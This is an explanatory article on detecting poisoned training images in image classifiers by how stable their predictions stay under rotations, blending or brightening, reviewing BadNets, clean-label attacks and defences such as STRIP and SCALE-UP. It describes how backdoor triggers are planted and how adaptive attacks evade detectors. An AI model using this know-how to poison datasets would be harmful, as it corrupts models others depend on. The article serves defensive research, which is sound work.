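# Testing training images for poison by the stability of predictions under random transformations

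## Poisoned training images and the question the test asks

Data poisoning is tampering with the examples a machine-learning model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker wants. A typical case in image classification uses CIFAR-10, a public collection of 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and frog. An attacker takes a photograph of a frog, draws a small grid in the bottom right corner, changes the label to "aeroplane" and puts the picture back, then does the same to a few thousand other pictures of cats, ships and lorries. A classifier trained on this collection recognises frogs and ships about as well as before, because most of its examples are unaltered, but it also learns to classify pictures with a grid in that corner as aeroplanes.

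Chen, Wu and Wang (2022), in *Effective Backdoor Defense by Exploiting Sensitivity of Poisoned Samples*, ran an attack of this kind with 10% of the training set (5,000 pictures) poisoned. Their network classified 91.64% of ordinary test pictures correctly and put every test picture with the grid into the attacker's class. The attacker needs no access to the training itself, only a way to get pictures into the training set, and people who build large image collections often take pictures from sources they cannot vouch for. Wang and Luan's survey of attacks on AI systems, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), still lists poisoning beside harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks as a way of corrupting a model through data.

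The extra rule that a model learns from poisoned data is called a backdoor. It makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer (the target class) whenever a certain pattern (the trigger) is present. The terms go back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). Its examples included a handwritten digit with a small "x" in the corner and a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note, which a classifier mistook for a speed limit sign. In *BadNets*, the attacker ran the whole training process for the victim. The tests described here concern a weaker attacker, who can only slip images into the training data. In both cases, the usual check, measuring accuracy on images held back from training, misses the backdoor because those images don't carry the trigger.

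To measure whether an attack worked, researchers put the trigger on test pictures that do not belong to the target class and count how many the model assigns to it. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write this attack success rate as

Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ],

where f is the model, T(x) the picture x with the trigger added, y its true class and t the target class. The condition y ≠ t leaves out real aeroplanes, which a model should call aeroplanes with or without a grid.

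### False labels, true labels and the amount of poison

The frog labelled "aeroplane" is an example of dirty-label poisoning, in which the altered picture has a label that anyone looking at it can see is false. Turner and colleagues showed that a classifier can help find such pictures. They trained one on 1,024 clean examples and ran it on a training set of 50,000 pictures, 100 of them poisoned. They then inspected the pictures whose labels the classifier gave the lowest probability, and found about 20 of the poisoned ones among the first 300 or so.

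Clean-label poisoning leaves the true label in place, so an attacker targeting the aeroplane class puts the trigger only on real images of aeroplanes. Adding the trigger alone hardly works. When Turner and colleagues added it to 25% of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one choice of target class. A network can already recognise an aeroplane by its shape, so training gives little weight to a pattern in the corner. They therefore distorted the aeroplanes slightly first, enough to make them hard to classify but not enough to make the label look wrong. The trigger is then easier to learn than the aeroplane's shape.

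The poisoning rate is the share of training images that the attacker has altered, and papers quote it as a share of either the target class or the whole training set. For a label-consistent attack, *HaS-Nets* (2020), a paper on a defence against backdoors, gives it as 25% of the target class. In CIFAR-10, where each class has 5,000 training images, that would be 1,250 images, or 2.5% of the whole set. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a detector of that name, reports an attack success rate of 100% with only 0.3% of the whole CIFAR-10 training set poisoned, about 150 images.

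Eight attacks recur in the experiments. They differ in ways that matter a good deal once somebody starts rotating and blurring the pictures.

| Attack | What the trigger looks like | Label |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | A small visible patch in a corner, for example a 3×3 black-and-white pattern | False |
| Blend | A second picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, laid faintly over the whole image | False |
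| SIG | Faint regular stripes across the whole image, following a sine wave | True |
| Label-consistent | A small pattern, often dimmed, in all four corners of a slightly distorted picture | True |
| WaNet | A slight warp of the whole image, with no pattern added | False |
| ISSBA | A nearly invisible pattern that differs from one picture to the next | False |
| Sleeper Agent | A patch on the later inputs only; the training pictures carry a faint disturbance and no patch | True |
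| Narcissus | A faint, noise-like pattern over the whole image | True |

WaNet's place in the table is debatable. Chen and colleagues say it requires control of the training process and leave it out of their experiments, while Lin and colleagues treat it as ordinary data poisoning and include it. Sleeper Agent is a difficult case for a different reason. Its poisoned training images do not contain the trigger patch, so transforming them cannot disturb it.

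### The test in four steps

Suppose a company has bought a training set and wants to know which pictures to throw out. It does not know the trigger or the target class, or whether there is any poison at all. A stability test goes like this:

1. Train a preliminary model on the suspect data, poison included.
2. Make several copies of each training picture, each with a random change: a rotation, a crop, some blur or some noise.
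3. Run the picture and its copies through the preliminary model and measure how much the output changes.
4. Rank all the pictures by that change and flag those at one end of the ranking.

A classifier's output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. If p(x) is that list for the picture x, and x₁ to x_J are the J transformed copies, then a stability score has the general form

S(x) = (1/J) · [ d(p(x), p(x₁)) + … + d(p(x), p(x_J)) ],

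where d is some measure of the distance between two lists. Lin and colleagues take for d the largest change in the probability of any single class, and use three noisy copies. Chen and colleagues compare the network's internal features in place of its final probabilities, a variant known as feature consistency. Despite the name, a large stability score means a large change.

Suppose the preliminary model gives the marked frog a probability of 0.98 for "aeroplane", and three randomly rotated copies get 0.97, 0.95 and 0.10. The third rotation has spoiled the grid, so the model classifies that copy as a frog again. The changes are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.88, so the score is about 0.31. An unmarked frog, whose probability for "frog" goes from 0.90 to 0.85, 0.80 and 0.88, scores about 0.06. If the grid also survives the third rotation and that copy gets 0.96, the marked frog's score drops to 0.02, below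 the unmarked frog's. The trigger survival rate, q, is the share of random transformations after which the trigger still produces the target class. It is two thirds in the first version of the example and 1 in the second.

Some methods, such as the one by Chen and colleagues, flag the images whose outputs change most, while others, such as the one by Lin and colleagues, flag those whose outputs change least.

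The two groups seem to have studied much the same problem. Both used CIFAR-10 and residual networks of about the same size, and both attacked them with BadNets, Blend and SIG. Each group reports that the poisoned images were at the end of the ranking where it looked for them. The groups also divide the ranking differently. Chen and colleagues treat the top 5% as poisoned and the bottom 20% as clean, and leave the rest undecided. Lin and colleagues derive a threshold from a calibration set, a small set of images known to be clean.

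### The preliminary model must have learned the backdoor

If a network hasn't learned the backdoor, the grid is only a few odd pixels, and rotating the marked frog affects the prediction much as rotating any other frog would. The test therefore can't detect the poisoned image until the network has learned the backdoor. Lin and colleagues applied their test to the same network at different points in its training, on CIFAR-10 with a BadNets trigger. After 20 passes through the data, the attack success rate was 82.9%, and the test caught 88.1% of the poisoned images while wrongly flagging 9.8% of the clean ones. After 100 passes, the attack success rate was 98.8%, and the test caught 98.5% of the poisoned images while wrongly flagging 4.5% of the clean ones.

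That fits the explanation, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The extra training also makes the network better at clean pictures, and even the earliest version had largely learned the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't test a model that has failed to learn it. The test can also miss poisoned images when the network has learned the backdoor well. When Lin and colleagues made the largest class 200 times the size of the smallest (an imbalance ratio of 200), the fully trained network had an attack success rate of 100%, yet the test caught only 84.3% of the poisoned images.

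In practice the defender cannot check the condition, because measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Lin and colleagues argue that this matters little, because if the preliminary model has not learned the backdoor, the attack has failed. That seems right as long as the final model trains on the same data in the same way. But if the final training run is much longer than the preliminary one, the final model could learn a backdoor that the preliminary model did not. The published detection rates give little evidence of how often this would happen, since they come mostly from attacks that worked. The main comparison by Lin and colleagues, for instance, uses only poisoned sets with an attack success rate above 90%.

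### Cleaning a training set and screening inputs

The same measurement is used for two tasks. *Defenses in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a survey organised by the stages of a system's life, lists the detection of poisoned data at two of those stages. Before the final training, the defender splits a whole dataset into a cleaned part and a suspicious part. Once the system is in use, the defender must decide whether a single newly submitted picture carries a trigger.

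Someone cleaning a dataset can rank all the images and compare each one's label with the model's prediction. Someone screening inputs to a deployed model has no ranking or labels and needs a threshold fixed in advance. Unlike a deployed model, which receives new inputs, the preliminary model used for cleaning has already trained on the images being tested, and this alone can affect how stable its predictions are.

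In clean-label poisoning, even the pictures that carry the trigger differ between training and deployment. If the poisoned training images show aeroplanes, the model may still predict "aeroplane" when a transformation hides the trigger. At deployment the attacker puts the trigger on images of frogs, and hiding it should change the prediction. Good results in screening deployment inputs are therefore only indirect evidence that a test can find poisoned training images, and vice versa. The literature does not always separate the two tasks. The comparison by Lin and colleagues includes STRIP and SCALE-UP, which were designed to screen inputs, as ways of finding poisoned training images.

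### Counting hits and false alarms

Take a training set of 50,000 pictures with 500 poisoned, 1% of the whole, and a test that produces these counts:

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Clean | 2,475 | 47,025 | 49,500 |
| Total | 2,925 | 47,075 | 50,000 |

The true-positive rate is the share of poisoned images that the test flags, here 450 of 500, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags, here 2,475 of 49,500, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned, here 450 of 2,925, or about 15%. So even when a test has a high true-positive rate and a low false-positive rate, most of the images it flags can be clean.

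Precision depends heavily on how much poison there is. With 5,000 poisoned pictures instead of 500 and the same true-positive and false-positive rates, the test would flag 4,500 poisoned pictures and 2,250 clean ones, raising precision to 67%. It would also miss 500 poisoned pictures, more than three times the 150 or so with which Lin and colleagues planted a backdoor. Turner and colleagues found about 20 poisoned pictures among the first 300 they inspected, which means a false-positive rate of only 0.6%, but a true-positive rate of 20% and a precision of about 7%.

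All three figures change when the threshold moves. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Papers often shorten the name to AUC, and sometimes use that for the accuracy of the classifier, as Lin and colleagues appear to do. An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the scores separate poisoned images from clean ones well, but the method ranks them in the wrong order. If flagging the images whose predictions change most gives an AUROC of 0.1, flagging those whose predictions change least would give 0.9 on the same scores.

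## The view that poisoned images change more

*Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens to a backdoor when the trigger on a new input differs a little from the one in the training data. Most attacks until then used what the paper calls a static trigger, which has the same look and position in every poisoned training image and every later input. But a user may resize or flip a picture before classifying it, and then the trigger no longer matches. Chen and colleagues' test for training sets, published two years later, applies a similar idea to training images. Baoyuan Wu was an author of both papers.

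### Triggers out of place

Li and colleagues poisoned a quarter of the CIFAR-10 training set with a 3×3 square of black and grey pixels and trained two networks on it, VGG-19 and ResNet-34. With the square in its usual corner, the attack success rate was 100%. When they moved it by two or three pixels, less than a tenth of the picture's width, the rate fell below 50%. Making the grey pixels darker than their original value of 128, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), also cut the rate sharply, but making them lighter had no effect. So the trigger on a new picture doesn't have to be an exact copy, as long as it is bright enough and in the right place.

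The effect of position is surprising because a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, applies the same small filters to every part of a picture and should recognise a pattern wherever it appears. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of trigger designs, reports a similar effect. In some cases, the networks seemed to use the trigger's absolute position and learned the trigger more easily as a result.

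A defender who doesn't know where the trigger is can still move it by transforming the whole picture. Li and colleagues tried a left-right flip and an operation they call ShrinkPad, which shrinks the picture by a few pixels and places it at a random position on a black background of the original size. The attack success rates for ResNet-34 were as follows:

| Transformation before classification | BadNets | Blended square | Label-consistent |
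|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Flip | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| ShrinkPad, 2 pixels | 14.9% | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| ShrinkPad, 4 pixels | 1.5% | 1.8% | 4.8% |

The flip does not disrupt the label-consistent attack because that attack's trigger is symmetrical and looks the same, in the same place, after the flip. The trigger survival rate q is therefore about 1 for this attack, but it is below 0.01 for BadNets with the same transformation and type of network. The blended attack in this experiment used a small square at 20% opacity, so the figures are weak evidence about attacks that lay a faint picture over the whole image.

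Flipping the pictures lowered accuracy on clean ones by less than one percentage point, and the four-pixel ShrinkPad lowered it by about three. The flip therefore changed the prediction for nearly every picture with the BadNets square but had little effect on overall accuracy for clean pictures. A stability test needs this difference, though these pictures were new inputs and not training images.

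Photographing a printed image can disturb its trigger in much the same way. In *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), a shorter paper on the same findings, the group printed some CIFAR-10 pictures with the trigger and photographed the prints from near and far. The ordinary BadNets backdoor failed on the photographs.

Li and colleagues recommended moving the picture's contents because changes that left everything in place hardly helped. When they added random noise to the inputs, accuracy on clean pictures fell to 36.4% at the strongest setting while the BadNets attack still succeeded every time, so the noise changed predictions for the clean pictures and not the poisoned ones. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023) later based a test for new inputs on this unevenness, since pictures with a trigger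 withstand some kinds of damage far better than others, while clean pictures withstand most kinds about equally well.

### The overfitting explanation

Chen and colleagues look at a network's features, the list of numbers it computes just before its last layer turns them into class probabilities. In ResNet-18, the network they mostly use, the list has 512 numbers. Pictures with similar features get similar class probabilities. In a well-trained network, the features of frog pictures form one cluster and those of ship pictures form another.

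Earlier research had noticed that, in a network with a backdoor, the features of poisoned images form a cluster of their own. These images may show cats, ships and lorries, and share only the trigger and the label "aeroplane". If their features are nearly the same, the trigger must be determining those features, and the objects must have very little effect on them.

Chen and colleagues conjecture that this happens because triggers vary much less than objects. Frogs differ in pose, colour and background, so a network can only learn to recognise them by finding features shared by thousands of different pictures. The grid in the corner is the same every time, so the network can fit it exactly, and nothing in training requires it to recognise a grid that is tilted or in the middle of the picture. Chen and colleagues call this overfitting to the trigger.

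If the conjecture is right, rotating a poisoned frog image should stop the network from responding to the grid. The frog is still visible, and the network has learned to recognise frogs from many varied examples, so the image's features should move out of the poisoned cluster and towards those of clean frogs. A clean frog image's features start among those of other clean frogs and should stay near them when the image is rotated. The poisoned image's features should therefore change much more.

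### The feature-consistency score

The score measures how far an image's features travel:

Δ(x) = ‖ f(x) − f(τ(x)) ‖²

Here f(x) is the list of features for the image x, and τ(x) is the transformed copy of x. The defender computes the score by adding up the squared differences between f(x) and f(τ(x)) over all positions in the lists.

Because the score compares features, it can register a change that leaves the predicted class as it was. It doesn't use the image's label either. The drawback is that a squared distance has no natural upper limit, unlike a change in probability, which can't exceed 1. A score of 5 may be high in one network and ordinary in another, and the score did worse in two networks with longer feature lists. Chen and colleagues therefore set no fixed threshold and rank the images instead. Their full procedure is:

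1. Train a network on the suspect data for two epochs (complete passes through the data), without the usual random crops and flips.
2. Fine-tune it for a few more epochs with a loss that pushes the centres of the classes apart.
3. Make one altered copy of each image, rotated by a random angle of less than 180 degrees and shifted sideways and up or down, and compute Δ.
4. Rank the images by Δ and split them into the lowest 20%, the highest 5% and the rest.

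On CIFAR-10 this gives 10,000 supposedly clean images, 2,500 supposedly poisoned ones and 37,500 undecided.

Chen and colleagues found that after only two epochs, the network already assigned more than 90% of the training images with the trigger to the target class. That fits their view that the trigger is an easy pattern to learn. They left out the crops and flips because the test works only if the network learns the backdoor, and these would interfere with that.

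Leaving them out probably also makes the trigger more fragile, because random crops and flips would show the network the trigger in several positions, and it might learn to recognise a trigger that has moved. Li and colleagues also kept the trigger still during training by cropping the pictures first and adding the square afterwards, so that it was always in the same corner. In both studies, some of the trigger's fragility may come from the way the network was trained. The defender can train the preliminary model in whatever way makes poison easiest to find, so this is no objection to the test, but the same images might look more stable in a network trained in the ordinary way.

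Making only one copy per image saves time, but the result then depends on a single random transformation. If the angle and shift happen to be small, the trigger may survive, and the poisoned image may score low enough to count as clean. Chen and colleagues mention finding about five poisoned images in the group their method classified as clean. They don't explain why, but a few mild transformations would account for it.

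### Why clean-label poison escaped the score at first

Without the fine-tuning in step 2, the score separated poisoned from clean images for the dirty-label attacks BadNets, Blend and Trojan. It failed on two clean-label attacks, SIG and the label-consistent attack, where the scores of poisoned and clean images overlapped.

Chen and colleagues attribute this to where the clusters lie. If a rotation spoils the trigger on a poisoned frog labelled "aeroplane", the image's features move from the poisoned cluster to the distant frog cluster. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned image is an aeroplane, so its features move to the cluster of clean aeroplanes instead. The squared distance between the centres of the poisoned and clean aeroplane clusters was only 0.25, so the features change little even if the transformation disturbs the trigger just as thoroughly.

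To check this, they first fine-tuned the network with a loss that pushed the poisoned cluster away from the others. The squared distance rose from 0.25 to 17.19, and the score now separated the poisoned images well. A real defender can't do this, because it requires knowing which images are poisoned. So they replaced it with a loss that uses only the labels in the dataset:

L = (1/N²) · Σ (cᵢ · cⱼ) / (‖cᵢ‖ ‖cⱼ‖), summed over all pairs of different classes i and j,

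where N is the number of classes and cᵢ is the average feature list of all the images labelled i. Each term is the cosine of the angle between two class centres, so lowering the loss makes the centres point in different directions. This raised the squared distance between poisoned and clean aeroplanes to 4.96, less than a third of what the informed version achieved, but enough for the score to separate them. It also widened the gap for the dirty-label attacks.

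A rough calculation shows why the distance matters so much. Let D be the squared distance from the poisoned cluster to the cluster of the image's true class, c the typical score of a clean image, and v the score of a poisoned image whose trigger has survived. The average score of the poisoned images is then about

q·v + (1 − q)·D,

where q is the trigger survival rate. Suppose c is 1 and v is 0.2 (both values are invented). With D at 0.25, the average stays below 1 even if the transformation destroys every trigger. With D at 4.96, poisoned images score higher on average than clean ones as long as q is below about 0.83.

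The calculation assumes that fine-tuning doesn't change c and v, but it might. The loss depends only on the directions of the class centres, so it doesn't stop all the features from growing longer, which would raise the scores of clean images too. Chen and colleagues don't report how far the clean images moved before and after fine-tuning. Their histograms of the scores are therefore better evidence for the repair than the rise from 0.25 to 4.96.

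It is also unclear why the repair works. Poisoned and clean aeroplanes have the same label, so the loss averages them into a single centre and has no term that pushes the two groups apart. Chen and colleagues report the separation only as an observation. A smaller problem for anyone repeating the experiment is that they describe this step as 5 epochs of fine-tuning but list 10 in their settings. The difference could matter for clean-label attacks, where the method depends entirely on this step.

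### What the experiments found

Chen and colleagues chose eight attacks: BadNets with one target class, BadNets in an "all-to-all" version that relabels each poisoned image as the next class, Trojan, Blend with two different overlays, SIG, the label-consistent attack and ISSBA. Their datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and 100,000 training images.

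The results tables cover 15 of the 24 possible attack-dataset pairs, because Chen and colleagues report only attacks with a success rate above 85%. The tables include SIG and the label-consistent attack only for CIFAR-10. On the ImageNet subset, clean-label attacks succeeded less than 5% of the time, so there was no working backdoor to find. The evidence for the clean-label repair therefore comes from one dataset with ten classes.

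Chen and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 10% in the main experiments and also tried four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 at 5% and 20%. For the dirty-label attacks with one target, the 10% was a share of the images outside the target class, or 4,500 images on CIFAR-10. For the clean-label attacks, it was a share of the target class, or 500 images, which is 1% of the whole set.

With BadNets on CIFAR-10, all the images in the top 5% were poisoned, and the bottom 20% were clean to within rounding. Chen and colleagues say that precision at both ends was close to 100% in most cases. But the top group has only 2,500 images, which is at most 56% of the 4,500 poisoned images, and most of the others must be among the undecided. With SIG, the top group is five times as large as the number of poisoned images, so its precision can't exceed 20%, however good the ranking is. Chen and colleagues give neither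 a true-positive rate nor an AUROC for the whole ranking, either of which would have made the attacks easier to compare.

They did compare their score with three others by using each to choose the images for the same backdoor-removal procedure. With the feature-consistency score, the attack success rate ended below 0.5% for BadNets, Blend, SIG and the label-consistent attack. The best of the other scores, which is based on how quickly the network learns each image, worked well against most of these attacks but left a success rate of 24.72% for Blend. This comparison tests the ranking and the removal together, and a removal step that tolerates wrongly chosen images can make up for a poor ranking, as the low precision with SIG suggests.

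The score did poorly in an independent test. In *LFPD*, Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024) tried it on three attacks designed to stop poisoned images from forming their own cluster. These attacks add "cover" images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network can't predict the target class from the trigger alone and must also use the rest of the image. Guo and colleagues poisoned 0.3% of CIFAR-10 and added an equal number of cover images.

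| Attack | Attack success rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaCT | 86.4% | 100% | 91.7% |
| Adap-blend | 84.4% | 85.3% | 80.6% |
| Adap-patch | 66.1% | 28.6% | 24.7% |

The AUROC was close to 0.5 or below it in all three cases, so the ranking was no better than chance. A poor choice of threshold can't explain this, because Guo and colleagues picked the one with the largest gap between the two rates, which a real defender couldn't do.

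Guo and colleagues attribute the failure to poisoned and clean features merging. That agrees with Chen and colleagues' account, in which a poisoned image moves a long way only because the trigger had dominated its features. But the test also used much less poison and a different network, EfficientNetV2, with the pictures enlarged to 192 by 192 pixels, so it doesn't show how much of the failure was due to the cover images.

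### Whether overfitting is the cause

Chen and colleagues illustrate their explanation with t-SNE, a method that plots long lists of numbers as points on a flat page. Before the transformation, the poisoned images form one clump. Afterwards they are near the clean images of the classes they really show, and the clean images have moved much less. Since t-SNE keeps close neighbours together but distorts longer distances, the plot is good evidence of where the poisoned images end up but not of how far they moved. The histograms are better evidence of that because they show the actual values of Δ, and the poisoned and clean images fall in clearly different ranges for BadNets and Blend.

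Chen and colleagues write that the scattering of the clump verifies the overfitting. But it shows only that the network relied on the trigger and that the transformation stopped the trigger from working. The same would happen with any feature that a network relies on and a rotation destroys, whether or not the network had overfitted to it. Chen and colleagues attribute the trigger's fragility to how little it varies. Testing that would require making the trigger vary more and seeing whether it became less fragile.

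Li and colleagues had done nearly that when they strengthened the attacks by randomly flipping the poisoned images and shrinking them by up to four pixels each time the network trained on them. The BadNets backdoor then worked 100% of the time under the same flip and ShrinkPad that had nearly disabled it before. When they shrank the test images by more than four pixels, the success rate fell steeply again. The network had apparently learned the trigger only in roughly the forms it had been shown, which supports the idea that a network shown a single form of a trigger learns a narrow rule.

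They also drew saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the most influence on a prediction. Before ShrinkPad, the map for a picture with the trigger centred on the trigger under both the ordinary and the strengthened attack. After ShrinkPad, the map for the ordinary attack shifted to the outline of the object, much as Chen and colleagues would expect, but the map for the strengthened attack stayed on the trigger.

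The overfitting explanation also doesn't seem to fit some attacks. *FLARE* (2024), a paper on cleaning poisoned datasets, reports that networks don't easily overfit to the poisoned images in all-to-all attacks or in untargeted ones, which have no single target class. Yet Chen and colleagues, using their score to pick out images, cut the success rate of the all-to-all BadNets attack from 88.01% to 0.56%. Both results can be right, because the perturbations that *FLARE* discusses amplify pixel values or alter the network's weights, and neither moves the trigger. A rotation can disable a trigger that the network relies on even if the network never overfitted to it.

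The strengthened attack is the more serious problem for the view that poisoned images change more. Its trigger dominated the prediction as fully as in the ordinary attack, and flipping and shrinking the image hardly affected it. A dominant trigger makes a poisoned image's prediction unstable only if the transformation disables the trigger. If the trigger survives, changes to the rest of the image can have little effect, and the prediction may change less than a clean image's would.

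## The view that poisoned images change less

An attacker wants the trigger to determine the prediction whatever else is in the picture. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a face-recognition system with a backdoor that gives anyone wearing a particular pair of black-rimmed glasses the access rights of one privileged person. The backdoor is most useful if it works for every face, from any angle and in any light, so the attacker trains the network to give the glasses far more weight than the face.

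The defender can use that reliability as a test. When a face has the glasses, even a drastic change to it should leave the prediction the same, while the same change to an ordinary picture should alter the prediction. An image is therefore suspect if its prediction stays the same under heavy disturbance.

Chen and colleagues, who flag images whose predictions change more, transform each image to disrupt the trigger, whereas STRIP leaves the trigger in place and disrupts the rest of the image.

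### Blending an image with others

STRIP screens inputs to a model already in use. The defender has some clean pictures but has never seen the trigger. For each incoming picture, the test works like this:

1. Draw N clean pictures at random. Gao and colleagues mostly use 100.
2. Blend each of them with the incoming picture, like a double exposure.
3. Run the blends through the model and compute the entropy of each prediction.
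4. Average the entropies and flag the picture if the average is below a threshold.

Gao and colleagues introduce the idea with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They poisoned 600 training digits by adding a small square in the corner and labeling them 7. The network's predictions varied a good deal when they blended a clean 8 with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. After they added the square to the 8, the network predicted 7 for every blend with the same digits.

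Entropy measures how widely a prediction spreads its probability over the classes:

H(p) = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_M log₂ p_M),

where M is the number of classes. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and about 3.32 when ten classes share it equally. Here are some invented predictions for the frog with the grid and for the same frog without it:

| Blended with | Frog with the grid | Entropy | Frog without the grid | Entropy |
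|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat | aeroplane 0.98, frog 0.02 | 0.14 | frog 0.50, cat 0.50 | 1.00 |
| A ship | aeroplane 0.98, frog 0.02 | 0.14 | frog 0.40, ship 0.40, aeroplane 0.20 | 1.52 |
| A lorry | aeroplane 0.98, frog 0.02 | 0.14 | lorry 0.75, frog 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.14 | | 1.11 |

STRIP would flag the frog with the grid for its low average.

Gao and colleagues describe this score as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula measures how uncertain each prediction is, not how much the predictions differ between blends. Suppose the network classified the three blends of the unmarked frog as a cat, a ship and a lorry, each with a probability of 0.98. The predicted classes would all differ, yet the average entropy would be 0.14, the same as for the frog with the grid. (Averaging the three predictions first and then taking the entropy would give about 1.69.) So the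 test needs a network whose predictions for blends of clean pictures are uncertain. On CIFAR-10 they were, with an average entropy of about 1. On MNIST the average was only about 0.2, which leaves much less room below it for a threshold.

### STRIP's error rates

The defender sets the threshold from clean pictures alone. Gao and colleagues assume that the entropies of clean pictures follow a normal distribution and choose the value below which a given share of them, such as 1%, should fall, which fixes the false-positive rate in advance. They then measured how many pictures with the trigger scored above the threshold and escaped detection, using 2,000 clean pictures and 2,000 with the trigger in each case. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

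| Dataset | Trigger | Average entropy of clean pictures | Missed at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Small square | 0.196 | 1.85% |
| MNIST | Heart | 0.189 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small pattern | 0.97 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 1.11 | 0% |
| GTSRB | Small pattern | 0.53 | 0% |

Gao and colleagues write that a 1% false-positive rate always kept the miss rate below 1%, but they report a miss rate of 1.85% for the square on MNIST. Lowering it to 0.75% required accepting 3% false positives. On CIFAR-10, the test made no errors with the small pattern, and the entropies were far apart. The lowest for any clean picture was 0.029, and the highest for any picture with the trigger was less than a hundred-millionth. The test also made no errors with a faint Hello Kitty laid over the whole image, but the corresponding entropies were 0.0035 and 0.0024, so a slightly different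 sample of pictures could have produced some errors.

The reasoning behind STRIP implies that it should fail when a trigger works only on certain classes, because the network's output then also depends on the rest of the picture, which blending changes. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They found that the entropies of pictures with and without the trigger still had different distributions, but concluded that a defender with no examples of the trigger could not use the difference. They list this kind of attack as an unsolved problem.

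They also tried to defeat their own test by blending poisoned pictures with clean ones, giving the blends random labels and adding them to the training set. The backdoor still worked 99.95% of the time, and the entropies of pictures with and without the trigger now overlapped. The entropy of every clean picture also rose above 3, close to the maximum for ten classes, so a defender who knows what entropies to expect could tell that the model is odd, but not which pictures carry the trigger.

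### Triggers that blending weakens

Five combinations of dataset and trigger are a small sample. *MISA* (Kiourti, Li and colleagues, 2021), a paper on a rival detector, tested STRIP on 376 networks with backdoors. The triggers included patches of several sizes at the edge or in the centre of the picture, scattered pixels, noise and Instagram-style colour filters. With the threshold set for 1% false positives, STRIP caught 87.8% of the pictures with a trigger on CIFAR-10, 71.9% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), 49.8% on MNIST and 26.2% on GTSRB. Results varied widely between networks, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points on GTSRB, so the perfect score Gao and colleagues obtained there with one trigger is weak evidence of how well STRIP detects others.

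One cause is that blending sometimes damages the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues show a traffic sign whose trigger disappears when they blend the sign with a picture that is white in the same place. A trigger depends on contrast with its surroundings, which the second picture can remove. The network then classifies the blend by what is still visible, and the entropy rises to about the level of a clean picture.

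On some GTSRB networks with the trigger in the main part of the image, the pictures with the trigger had higher entropy than the clean ones. This is the reverse of what STRIP relies on, so a test that flags low entropy would have picked out the clean pictures first. Kiourti and colleagues do not test why. One plausible reason is that a patch in the middle of a sign hides part of it. Once blending has weakened the patch, the image would contain neither a clear trigger nor a complete sign, and the network's predictions would be less certain than for a clean sign. The defender can't reverse the rule, because triggers elsewhere in the picture can still lower the entropy and the defender doesn't know where the attacker put the trigger.

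### Brightening every pixel

*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), which comes from a different group than *LFPD*, is based on Li and colleagues' finding that a trigger still works when its pixels are lighter. The defender can't tell which pixels belong to the trigger, so SCALE-UP brightens the whole image.

With pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness), SCALE-UP multiplies every value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 and cuts anything above 1 back to 1. A dark pixel of 0.05 becomes 0.15 in the first copy and 0.55 in the last. A pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.9 and is at full brightness in the other four copies. By the last copy, every value above about 0.09 has reached the limit, so an ordinary daylight photograph is mostly white with a few dark remnants. The score is the share of copies that keep the label of the original:

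SPC(x) = (number of the five copies with the same label as x) / 5.

A clean image of a frog scores 0.4 if its five copies are classified as frog, frog, bird, aeroplane and aeroplane. If all five copies of the frog with the grid are classified as aeroplane, that image scores 1 and the test flags it. SCALE-UP needs only the predicted labels, so it also works on a commercial service that doesn't return probabilities.

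Guo and colleagues checked that predictions stay steady because of the backdoor and not because of the trigger's appearance. They brightened pictures with and without a trigger. In a network trained on clean data, confidence in the original prediction fell for both kinds of picture. In networks with a BadNets or ISSBA backdoor, it fell only for the pictures without the trigger.

### The kernel-regression theorem

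*SCALE-UP* also contains a theorem meant to explain the effect. It replaces the network with kernel regression, which classifies a picture x by a weighted vote of all the training images. A training image xᵢ has the weight

K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−2γ ‖x − xᵢ‖²), with γ > 0,

so images that resemble x pixel by pixel count for more. Let N_b be the number of clean training images and N_p the number of poisoned ones. The theorem states that as N_p approaches N_b, a picture with the trigger gets the target label after multiplication by any n ≥ 1.

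In outline, the proof pairs each poisoned training image with a clean one that differs from it only in the trigger. If the brightened picture is nearer to the poisoned image in each pair, the target class gets at least half the vote. Take one pixel of the trigger, with brightness a, and suppose the clean image has brightness b in that place. Brightening turns a into n·a. The squared distance to the clean image minus the squared distance to the poisoned one is then

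(n·a − b)² − (n·a − a)² = (a − b)² + 2(n − 1)·a·(a − b).

The first term on the right is never negative. The proof assumes that the second term averages to about zero over the trigger and the training images, so the poisoned images are nearer.

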